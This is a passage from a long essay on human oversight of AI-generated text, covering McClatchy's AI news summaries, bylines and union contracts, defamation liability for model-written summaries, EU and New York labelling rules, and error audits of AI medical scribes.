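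The Norwegian papers mainly get the order of the checks right. A program does the easy check first, and a person who can answer for the article does the last one. Bergens Tidende also ties the number of short versions to its reporting, since each one has a reporter who has just written the full article. An American chain could adopt that rule immediately, but it works only while the reporter still has a job. After September, many of the stories in McClatchy's archive no longer have an author who can check a summary.

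### What a byline claims

McClatchy's papers label the same kind of text in different ways, mostly because their union contracts differ. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union when the tool arrived, the label credited the "reporting" to a named reporter and added that the story was produced with AI assistance. The Miami Herald's label reads "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. The Sacramento Bee names the story's editor, but for some summaries it names only "The Sacramento Bee staff".

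A byline on an ordinary article credits the reporter with gathering the facts and signals that she stands behind the words. With an AI version, she gathered the facts but may never have seen the sentences, so she may deserve the credit without being able to vouch for the wording.

McClatchy's managers mostly talk about credit. Kathy Vetter, its chief of staff for local news, argued that a label about AI plays down the "blood, sweat and tears" of the reporting. She has a point, because a summary without the reporter's name hides whose work it rests on. The company also had a commercial reason to use reporters' names. Its vice-president of local news said it needed them to show "authority" to Google.

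The reporters who went on strike were talking about responsibility. "We don't want the public to think that we sign off on this," Ariane Lange of the Sacramento Bee said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Lange covers traffic deaths and interviews the victims' families. She asks them to trust her, and her employer might then have a chatbot reduce what they said to five key takeaways. If the chatbot gets a detail wrong, the family will see her name and assume she wrote the summary.

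The reporters seem to be right on this point. Whoever asserts something vouches for its truth, and readers assume that the person named at the top of an article is vouching for it. Printing the name of a reporter who has not approved the text makes a false claim about who approved it. If Google also treats the name as a sign of reliability, it is relying on the same false claim.

But Vetter also gave a harder example at the meeting, saying that reporters at the Wichita Eagle and Raleigh's News & Observer had chosen to put their own bylines on AI drafts because they had substantially reworked them. If a reporter has rewritten a text and checked it against her notes, her byline is accurate even if AI wrote the first draft. Readers may still want to know that AI was used, but that is a separate question from who answers for the result.

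The Bee's "edited by" label describes the sign-off most accurately, provided the editor did edit. "The Sacramento Bee staff" doesn't identify who signed off, and AI disclosures often have the same weakness. The Guardian marks significant use of AI with a footnote, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. That article ends with a note that an AI assistant drafted it and a human edited it, so a reader who found a mistake could not tell which human was responsible.

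Reporters can also have less freedom to withhold their names than it seems. The Idaho Statesman's managers track page views, and reporters there worried that anyone who refused to sign AI versions would fall behind colleagues who agreed. Vetter told staff that the company would use reporters' bylines where a contract did not let them remove their names. Those bylines are weak evidence that the reporters accepted responsibility for the work.

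### What the unions won

The most important ruling so far concerns Politico, the American political news outlet. Its union contract required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would materially affect members' work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It later gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports from Politico's journalism. The union took both to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract.

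So a publisher that promises human oversight in a contract can lose a case for failing to provide it, even over a product its newsroom did not build. Readers have no such remedy when a newspaper ignores its published principles. The case was fairly easy because no journalist reviewed the live summaries before they went out. An arbitrator would find it much harder to judge an editor who had approved eighty summaries in a shift. She would have provided some oversight, and if the contract did not specify how thorough it had to be, the arbitrator would have little basis for deciding whether it was enough.

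This may be why some publishers resist even the simple version. The New York Times already requires people to guide and review any use of generative AI. When its union proposed writing a human-oversight requirement into its contract, managers rejected or altered that proposal and most of the union's others, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They argued that the technology is changing and they need flexibility. McClatchy struck a similar sentence from a draft contract, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in January 2026.

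The argument has some force, since a contract lasts for years and nobody knows what these tools will be able to do by the time it ends. AP reviews its AI guidelines monthly and updates them every six months, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. But flexibility is a better reason for leaving a particular tool or procedure out of a contract than for leaving out the principle that somebody must check the work. An employer that expects to keep that principle gives up little by promising it, so one that refuses presumably sees some chance of wanting to drop it.

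The McClatchy unions first challenged the company over notice. Several of their contracts require it to give notice, normally 30 days, before introducing major new technology, and at least five unions filed grievances, which are formal claims that an employer has broken the contract. In July 2026 union members at papers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that goes well beyond notice. It bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, and from disciplining members for a chatbot's mistakes. Staff at the Centre Daily Times unionised and won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without a penalty.

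The ban on discipline addresses the danger Elish described, that whoever is closest to the machine gets blamed. It may be too generous to a reporter who had plenty of time and didn't check the draft. It also protects only union members. The union's count of 90 jobs cut at McClatchy leaves out the editors who were laid off. If an editor outside the union puts her name on an AI version so that a reporter doesn't have to, she takes on the risk of blame, and the ban doesn't protect her.

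None of these contracts kept staffing from falling. Two months after the Idaho agreement, McClatchy laid off ten of the union's members at the Statesman. Bryan Clark, one of the ten, says the union will go to arbitration if the company uses AI to do their work, which he will have to prove. The Sacramento Bee's contract similarly bars the company from introducing AI in a way that leads "directly" to layoffs, and Lange has noted how loosely that word can be read. A company that cuts jobs in September and expands its use of AI in March can describe the two decisions as unrelated, just as the three managers in the library example could.

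### The publishers' case

Publishers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a summary of a reported story is about the safest thing a newsroom can have a model write. A reporter has established the facts, an editor has approved them, and readers who doubt the summary can click through to the original. Bergens Tidende's experience offers limited support for this. Many stories also matter too little to justify a long check. If a summary of the supermarket story gets a detail about the scales wrong, the paper can correct it in minutes.

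Suppose that dealing with an escaped error in such a summary takes one hour, instead of the ten in the earlier example, and that repairing an error before publication still takes ten minutes. By Lijo's threshold, an editor new to the story, who needs an average of five minutes to find a fault, should check only if more than 10% of the summaries are faulty. If the reporter can find a fault in an average of one minute, she should check once the error rate passes 2%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the right amount of checking depends on who does it as well as on what the story is about.

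So the low-risk argument justifies light checks on some stories, but not on everything a tool can produce. A summary of an interview with a bereaved family has the same format as one about supermarket scales, but a mistake in the family's summary could do lasting harm. Some of McClatchy's versions may not be summaries in the ordinary sense either, because the tool can write up to 1,500 words for a new audience. If the original story had only 1,100, the tool has to add text, and the editor can't check all of it against the original. Even in the Daily Beast's 150-word AI summaries, an error got through despite safeguards, according to *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026).

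The publishers' other argument is financial. Local papers have lost much of the advertising that used to pay for reporters, and a reporter who doesn't have to rewrite her own story can spend that time on the next one. Cleveland's Plain Dealer has used AI to let reporters concentrate on reporting instead of writing. Quartz fills its website with cheap articles, but it also produces newsletters and recently launched a six-part investigative podcast, which those articles may help to support.

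McClatchy makes the same case. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* reports that the company faced a $34 million drop in revenue. When McClatchy announced the September layoffs, an executive wrote to staff that it would invest in reporting that is "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate". That is hard to reconcile with the cuts, which removed the city hall reporters in Miami and Tacoma and the only Spanish-speaking reporter at the Tri-City Herald. A model that summarises existing stories cannot replace their work. In answer to a formal request from the Idaho union, the company said the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages.

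A publisher could still cut reporters now and use the savings to hire others later, but only if the AI versions earn something. The evidence from McClatchy is mixed so far, since the AI versions have brought in traffic but the company's subscriber figures are weaker.

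## Editorial liability: what a publisher owes for text a model wrote

A publisher that measures the traffic from its AI versions also has to consider what it might pay in court if one is false. The main risk is a claim for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Judges developed most of this law for text written by people, and much of it depends on what the writer and her editors knew. The best-known lawsuits over AI text are against the companies that make the models, so older cases are the main guide to how a court would treat an editor who approved a false draft.

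### One summary, two false sentences

Suppose a newspaper reporter covers a state audit of school meals. The reporter writes that a caterer received the same $40,000 payment twice and returned the second one, and that a state senator had asked for the audit. A model turns the story into bullet points. According to one, the caterer kept $40,000 she was not owed, and according to another, the senator is under investigation over the contract. The editor has ninety seconds for each draft, like the two editors in the earlier example who received 400 drafts a day. She reads the bullet points, finds them clear and approves them.

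In an American court, the caterer and the senator would each have to show roughly the following:

1. The newspaper communicated the statement to other people.
2. Readers would understand it to be about the person suing.
3. It is a statement of fact, and it is false.
4. It would damage that person's reputation.
5. The newspaper was at fault, to a degree that depends on who is suing.
6. The person suffered harm, unless the law presumes it.

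The first four are easy here. It doesn't help the newspaper that a program composed the words, because the newspaper published them. Section 230, an American law of 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, such as readers' comments. But it is hard to describe a summary as somebody else's post when the newspaper generated it with its own tool and ran it as its own journalism.

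The newspaper might argue that the correct story appeared directly below the summary. In Charleston v News Group (1995), Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim by two soap-opera actors over a headline and doctored photographs, because the article explained that the pictures were fake and the law assumes that an ordinary reader reads all of it. But in Kaelin v. Globe (1998), an American appeals court let a jury decide whether a tabloid's front-page headline was defamatory, even though the story on page 17 cleared the man. The American approach suits summaries better, because they are meant to spare people the full story. The Miami Herald ran its bullet-point version of the supermarket story eight days after the original, so someone who read the bullet points might never have seen the original.

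### What the caterer has to prove

In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the US Supreme Court barred states from holding a news publisher liable to a private person without some fault. Most states settled on negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable publisher would. The caterer is almost certainly a private person, because selling school meals doesn't make anyone a public figure. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, lists as factors to weigh how urgent the news was, how much damage the statement would do if false, and what is customary in the profession. An audit summary is not urgent, and a false accusation that a named person kept public money would obviously be damaging.

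She therefore has a good case, however busy the editor was. The editor could have searched the story for "40,000" and read the sentence around it in ninety seconds. If the editor had the story and didn't look, a jury could easily find her careless.

The caterer's lawyer might prefer to argue that the newspaper was careless in how it staffed the desk. A company can be negligent in how it organises its work, separately from its vicarious liability for its employees' wrongs. The difference matters a great deal to the editor, because a claim about staffing can succeed without a finding that she did anything wrong.

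A well-known test for this kind of argument comes from Judge Learned Hand in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the newspaper could have given each draft 7.5 minutes instead of 1.5. Six more minutes of an editor's time at $40 an hour cost $4. If one draft in 2,000 contains a falsehood that would do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss per draft is $25. A longer check doesn't remove all of that. On the exponential curve with κ at five minutes, it raises the detection rate from 26% to 78%, which saves about $13. On these invented figures the short check is negligent, and it stays negligent until such falsehoods become rarer than about one in 6,500 drafts.

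The caterer would also have to show that the longer check would probably have made a difference. A reviewer who missed the error in the first ninety seconds would have found it about 70% of the time with six more minutes, which is more likely than not. But the summary could have misled readers in the same way by saying that she received the payment twice and leaving out that she gave the money back. If an omission like this takes fifteen minutes to find on average, the extra six minutes would have caught it only 33% of the time, and the staffing argument would fail. It is therefore hardest to prove that more staff would have helped when the error is one that people have the most trouble finding.

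I doubt that many juries would do this arithmetic. They would more likely ask what other newspapers do. If every desk gives a summary ninety seconds, that custom helps the defendant but doesn't settle the matter. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand and his colleagues held tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios that would have brought storm warnings, although few other owners supplied them. A newspaper's own rules can also count against it. A claimant can show a breach more easily when the rule requires a journalist to verify the facts, as dpa's does, than when it only requires somebody to "review" the text. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a publisher to keep its policy vague.

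New York protects publishers more. Under Chapadeau v. Utica Observer-Dispatch (1975), a private person suing over a matter of public concern has to show that the publisher was grossly irresponsible by the ordinary standards of the trade. The newspaper won even though it had wrongly reported who was at a party where police made drug arrests. The court noted that the reporter had consulted two authorities and that at least two people on the desk had checked the article. In this case staffing was evidence in the publisher's favour, but a newspaper with only one editor left on the desk could not offer the same evidence.

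### Why the senator would probably lose

The senator's case is much harder to prove. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The evidence must also be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than the caterer has to meet. The Court later extended the rule to public figures who hold no office.

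Under St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), a publisher shows reckless disregard only if it actually had serious doubts about the statement. Extreme carelessness is not enough, and neither is failing to investigate when a prudent person would have. An editor who reads a plausible bullet point and moves on has no doubts. The senator would have a strong case if she had opened the story, noticed that he had requested the audit, and approved the summary anyway, but he probably has no case because she never looked.

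This seems perverse, and the court acknowledged in St. Amant that critics could say its test rewards ignorance. It accepted that drawback because it feared a stricter rule would deter people from criticising officials. The justices had in mind a publisher who hears an allegation and prints it without enough checking. They are very unlikely to have imagined a newspaper that published an incorrect summary of its own accurate story.

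The newspaper's reporter knows the truth, but under Sullivan her knowledge is almost no help to the senator. The New York Times had printed an advertisement that contained errors about events in Alabama, and stories in its own files contradicted it. The court held that the files did not show that the Times knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. In the case of the school-meals summary, the law does not combine the knowledge of the reporter, who knows the truth but hasn't seen the false bullet point, with that of the editor, who has seen it but doesn't know it is false.

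If a reporter had invented the investigation, she would have known she was inventing it, and St. Amant gives fabrication as an example of when a publisher's claim of good faith will fail. When a model invents it, the sentence and the damage are the same, but nobody has the knowledge that would have made the newspaper liable. Matthias wasn't writing about libel, but this is closer to his responsibility gap than anything else considered here.

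The senator's lawyer could try to use what the managers knew about the tool, such as an internal memo estimating that 5% of its drafts are faulty. But the Supreme Court has also described actual malice as a high degree of awareness that a statement is probably false, and a manager who knows only the 5% figure would rightly think that any particular draft is probably fine. Even a bad tool would seldom have an error rate high enough to meet that standard.

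Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989) offers the senator a better route. An Ohio newspaper had printed a damaging claim about a candidate for judge without interviewing the witness who could best have confirmed or denied it, or listening to a tape the candidate had provided. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper because purposely avoiding the truth is different from failing to investigate. The senator would have a strong case if a manager had told editors to leave the original stories closed because they kept finding mistakes, but would probably lose if the manager's reason was that opening the stories slowed everyone down. Emails might show the reason, since Herbert v. Lando (1979) allows claimants to question journalists about their editorial decisions. The publishing system's logs could show whether the editor ever opened the story.

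The council leader in the library example is an elected official, so he too would probably recover nothing in an American court, even if the editor deserved her formal warning.

### Can a model count as a wire service?

Newspapers have always printed some text they did not check. A small paper in Florida cannot verify a report from Washington, so it relies on an agency such as AP. In Layne v. Tribune Co. (1933), Florida's Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had reprinted agency dispatches, and courts in many other states have since accepted this "wire-service defence". It usually requires that the agency was reputable, that the newspaper did not know the report was false, that nothing in the text should have alerted it, and that it reprinted the report without substantial change.

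A publisher would have trouble persuading a court that it could reasonably rely on a language model as it would on a news agency. The editor did not know the bullet point was false, and nothing in it looked wrong, but a model lacks the agency's reputation. Relying on AP is reasonable because its reporters and editors have gathered and checked the news. A model has checked nothing, and AP told its own journalists to treat this kind of source as unvetted.

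An injured person can also still sue the agency despite the defence. The company behind a model, however, may have disclaimed responsibility for accuracy in its terms of use, and may also have a good defence of its own.

The requirement about substantial change is probably the more practical problem. If a newspaper prints an AP story unchanged, the defence covers it. If a model condenses the story into bullet points and gets one wrong, the newspaper has changed the text, and AP never wrote the false sentence. Somebody therefore needs to read the condensed version, even though the newspaper could safely have printed the original unread. Somebody also needs to read the copy at a site like Quartz, which rewrites other outlets' articles and never had an agency's permission or reputation to rely on.

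A publisher does better to argue that it was careful than to rely on the comparison. An audit of several hundred drafts that found almost no errors would be decent evidence that skimming a weather summary was reasonable. It would be much weaker evidence for skimming a sentence that accuses a named woman of keeping public money, because a reasonable editor takes more care over accusations like that.

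### The same ninety seconds in England

In English law, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that a newspaper's statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. She doesn't have to prove that the statement was false or that the newspaper was at fault. Once she has shown serious harm, the newspaper needs a defence.

The leading example is Hulton v Jones. In 1908 a Sunday newspaper ran a humorous sketch about a churchwarden from Peckham named Artemus Jones misbehaving in Dieppe. The newspaper maintained that it had made him up. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister, sued and won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award. The newspaper's intention made no difference, because readers had taken the article to be about him. A publisher whose model invents a wrongdoer and happens to give him a real person's name is in the same position.

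The most relevant defence is publication on a matter of public interest, in section 4 of the 2013 Act. The newspaper must show that the statement was on such a matter and that it reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. To decide whether the belief was reasonable, judges look at what the journalists did before publication, including any steps they took to verify the statement and whether they asked the person it was about for a response. Judges must also allow for editorial judgement.

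An editor who never compared the bullet point with the story can hardly explain why she believed it was in the public interest to report that the senator, or an English MP in his place, was under investigation. The allowance for editorial judgement doesn't help her, since she didn't exercise any. An English newspaper that made only this short check would therefore probably lose its best defence against an MP, even though the same check protects an American newspaper from a senator.

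Few of these claims would get that far. The Defamation Act 1996 lets a publisher make an offer of amends, consisting of a correction, an apology and compensation, and judges often cut the damages substantially when the offer is prompt. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence unless she shows that the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory of her. The Court of Appeal has read this as requiring something close to recklessness, so a publisher that didn't check the statement is again at an advantage. An offer is sensible for a plainly false bullet point, because the injured person gets a correction quickly and nobody has to investigate the editor's workload.

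### Suing the company that made the model

Claims against model makers raise a different question, because usually no editor has reviewed a model's output to a user. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly named Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, as accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had no part in the case. The journalist realised the summary was false and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. It held that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and his own reasons to doubt it. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence, actual malice or damages.

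The ruling should worry editors more than it comforts them. The warnings that helped OpenAI would have counted against the journalist if he had published the summary, because they show that he knew the tool could make things up. Similarly, if a newspaper approves a false draft, the model maker can argue that it had warned a professional, who chose to publish the draft anyway.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim on damages. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes the complaint, which Wolf River filed in state court on 11 March 2025. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers told them that Google searches had shown the company settling a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, the government had never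 sued Wolf River. Unlike the journalist in Georgia, these readers allegedly believed what they saw and took their business elsewhere. Google itself also showed the text to the public, which makes it look much more like a newspaper than OpenAI did.

A Munich court accepted a version of that argument on 28 May 2026. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026) reports that the court held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000. The overviews had described an alleged fraud scheme, and Google returned a similar overview even after the companies concerned had sent a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not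 to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final.

If other courts follow the Munich judges, linking a summary to the correct story will not protect a newspaper either. The newspaper would be in a worse position than Google, since it employs someone to check the summary against the story before publication.

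Publishers have faced a few such claims too. In 2024 the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the news site BNN Breaking after Microsoft's MSN portal carried a BNN article that put his photograph on a report of somebody else's trial for sexual misconduct. BNN relied heavily on AI and seems to have done very little editing. A court would find it harder to judge a conscientious editor who had too many drafts to review.

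### When Europe requires a label

Defamation law applies only when somebody suffers harm and complains, but the European Union's AI Act has a disclosure rule that applies even when nobody does. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

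The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these conditions. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, which must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, nor does having a policy, running an automated check, or giving "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". One of the Commission's examples of text that needs a label without such review is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, which is almost identical to the library story.

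By that standard the school-meals summary needed a label, because the editor read it but checked none of its facts. The guidelines also reject having a second AI system review and edit articles if a human then checks only the grammar. VG's use of a second model is acceptable because journalists check the suggestions afterwards. If they trusted the screening so much that they stopped checking the substance, the exception would no longer apply, even though the documented workflow would be the same.

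The exception lapses if a model substantively alters a text after the editor has approved it. McClatchy's tool works on stories that editors have already approved and published, so a publisher using a similar tool for European readers could not rely on the original approval. Each new version, including a translation or a shorter version for phones, would need its own review or a label.

The duty belongs to the publisher. Journalists who use the software under their employer's instructions don't count as separate users with duties of their own. A person, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold editorial responsibility, and the guidelines call for the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find. This is fairer to the editor than a rule requiring her name, but a reader can find out who is legally responsible for a summary without learning who read it or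 how long they spent reading it.

### Does the exception reward nominal review?

The guidelines clearly mean to exclude nominal review. Whether they succeed depends on whether anyone can tell it apart from the real thing.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act lets a publisher of AI-written summaries either pay for proper checks and leave off the AI label, or skip the checks and print the label. Publishers would rather avoid the label, since people tend to rate a text lower when they think a machine wrote it. The cheapest way to avoid it is to have an editor click through the summaries, which readers can't distinguish from a proper check. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rule, but fines deter publishers only if the regulator has some chance of discovering the breach.

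The guidelines set no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of drafts per editor. They let media companies rely on their existing editorial processes and professional standards, which is reasonable where those processes are good. But a newspaper that reviews each summary for three minutes will still say it has a process. Under the guidelines, a policy alone is not enough, but that will matter only if somebody investigates. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

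Organisations can also use a voluntary code of practice to show that their review was adequate. The European Commission intends this especially for organisations outside the media, which have no professional editorial standards to cite. According to its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, organisations that don't join the code must show by equally adequate means that they meet the labelling obligations. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and many of them will be unfamiliar with newspapers.

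An authority could quickly calculate the average review time for AI summaries by asking a publisher how many it published on a given day, how many editors approved them and how many hours those editors worked. If the average was three minutes and the stories took five to read, the publisher would have to explain how its editors had checked the facts. It might have a good answer, such as that the reporters had done the checking. The authority wouldn't need to second-guess individual edits, which should reassure publishers who worry about officials judging their journalism.

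I think the exception currently rewards nominal review, though less than a rule that asked only for human approval would. Private lawsuits may do more to discourage nominal review. A publisher that omits the label is in effect claiming that a competent person checked the facts. If someone it has defamed obtains the logs and finds that the editor spent ninety seconds on the summary and never opened the story, the missing label is further evidence that the publisher knew what care was required and didn't take it.

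### New York drops the reviewer

New York's legislature considered requiring human review of AI-generated news but later dropped the requirement. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), usually called the FAIR News Act, began in July 2025 as a broad bill about newsroom work. Before a news organisation could publish content made wholly or materially by generative AI, a human worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify it would have had to review it. The bill would also have made employers tell their journalists which AI tools they used, and prohibited uses of generative AI that caused layoffs or cuts in hours.

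Like most newsroom policies, that draft set no minimum time for a review, but it did address how many people reviewed the work, as well as whether anyone did. A publisher could not have met the requirement while using the same software to justify cutting editorial staff.

None of this survived in the version that the New York State Legislature passed in June 2026, which only requires a conspicuous notice on news content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The Senate vote was 53 to 7 and the Assembly vote was 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The attorney general can seek a court order against a publisher, and a court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify how to count offences, but if a court treated every unlabelled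 summary as a separate offence, 200 of them in a day could cost a publisher $996,000.

Content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no notice. American copyright protects human authorship, so this exemption depends on whether a person contributed enough creative expression, not on whether the text is accurate. An editor who checks every figure and changes nothing has added no expression, while one who rewrites the sentences creatively without checking anything may have added enough. The European exception instead favors the editor who checks the figures.

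| What happens to the model's draft | Label under the EU guidelines? | Label under the New York bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | Yes | Yes |
| An editor checks every fact and changes nothing | No | Probably |
| An editor rewrites it creatively but checks no facts | Yes | Probably not |
| The reporter rewrites it and checks it against her notes | No | Probably not |

The answers under New York law are uncertain, partly because a summary may borrow enough of the reporter's wording to raise a separate copyright question. A publisher could argue that almost any summary of a human-written story is exempt. If courts agreed, the law would apply mainly to sites that do no reporting.

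Unions backed the narrower bill anyway. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, said in Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. He is right, as the disappearance of McClatchy's guidelines shows, but a labelling law doesn't make a promise of human review any more enforceable. Susan DeCarava of the NewsGuild of New York was more measured, calling the bill "a first legislative step" in the Writers Guild of America East's announcement, *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026).

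The main objection to the bill is constitutional. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the First Amendment protects editorial content far more than advertising, and that the bill would force newspapers to take a position on a public controversy. He also worries that officials could use court orders against publications they dislike. The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann objects that nobody knows how much help from a model makes an article "substantially" AI-created. If the legislature had kept the requirement that a person review every text, the free-speech problem would have remained, because required review arguably interferes with editing even more than a label does.

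Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act. It was among 388 bills awaiting her decision on 4 November (NYPIRG, 2026, *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate*), and no signature or veto appears to have been reported since. Later that month she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. She objected that it covered all such systems regardless of context and might be unconstitutional (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower but aims directly at the press, so that veto may not indicate what she will do. She could also sign it in return for amendments next year, as she did with at least five of the 61 bills in her November batch (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). If she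 signs the bill as it stands, it takes effect sixty days later, and a publisher could comply by labelling every summary without having anyone read them.

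## AI medical scribes: one clinician behind every note

A clinician has to read and sign every consultation note and answer for it, because other doctors will base treatment on it. When an AI scribe writes the draft, she is usually the only person who checks it. She has an advantage over most editors because she took part in the conversation the draft describes, but she may have very little time. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025 and found that about two-thirds of those who used a scribe saw at least 26 patients a day.

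### From speech to note

The usual measure of how accurately a scribe's speech-recognition software transcribes a consultation is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words people spoke, S is the number the software replaced with other words, D is the number it dropped, and I is the number it added. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate for professional human transcribers at about 6%. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, the best commercial system had an error rate of 5.4%.

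The measure counts every word equally, so it is a poor guide to harm. One system in the orthodontic test changed an instruction to wear a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a patient in England was wrongly told of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, after the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". In a 500-word letter, one missing word is an error rate of 0.2%. Software also often misses sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain.

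The language model that turns the transcript into a note has to choose what to include, and products differ greatly in what they choose. O'Kane and colleagues report that when several scribes documented the same encounter, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent across the notes. In another study, doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, and the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44% of the inventions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

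If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention, and inventions occur independently, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Inventions probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true share of affected notes lower.

The scribe can use the same recording to draft a letter to the patient and a referral to a specialist. A doctor who corrects an error in the note may therefore leave it in the letter.

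### One note in three

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes, because one product wrote two versions for each consultation.

Language models did most of the checking. One model went through every note twelve times, usually looking for one kind of error each time, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them as important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled their disagreements. After this, 618 errors remained, spread across 177 notes (31.3% of the total).

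Two of the products wrote notes of telephone calls that included physical examinations that hadn't happened. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still described a rash under "physical examination". The next doctor to read it would assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

Other notes contained medication errors. One listed half the correct maximum dose of paracetamol, and another replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

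A clinician who reads her note carefully should catch many of these errors, since she knows whether she examined the patient, but Fox and colleagues did not test whether clinicians do. They also gave the scribes no patient records, which in many clinics would supply the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of suspected errors without knowing what the models had decided. Of the suspected errors that the models had upheld, one clinician agreed with 20 of 21 and the other with all 12. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 in their samples that the models had rejected. Either clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags, or their standard was much less strict than the models'.

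### 28% or 97%

Fox and colleagues then used 115 of the notes to measure how much the standard matters. They had originally told the models to reject a suspected error if anyone could reasonably defend the text. Now they told one of the models to keep a suspected error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record. The notes and the list of suspected errors stayed the same.

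| Who judged the suspected errors | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, original instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, original instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, new instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A vendor could therefore truthfully report that either 28% or 97% of its notes contain an error. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates may mostly be comparing the instructions their reviewers followed. Studies with human reviewers have the same problem. Omissions make up between 54% and 86% of the errors in the published audits that Fox and colleagues discuss, but only 23% in their own audit.

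The higher figure is probably closer to how many drafts a signer has to correct, because the new instruction described an ordinary read before sign-off. By that standard, nearly every draft needs some correction, though often a minor one. The lower figure is a better estimate of how many drafts contain an indefensible error.

### What doctors change before they sign

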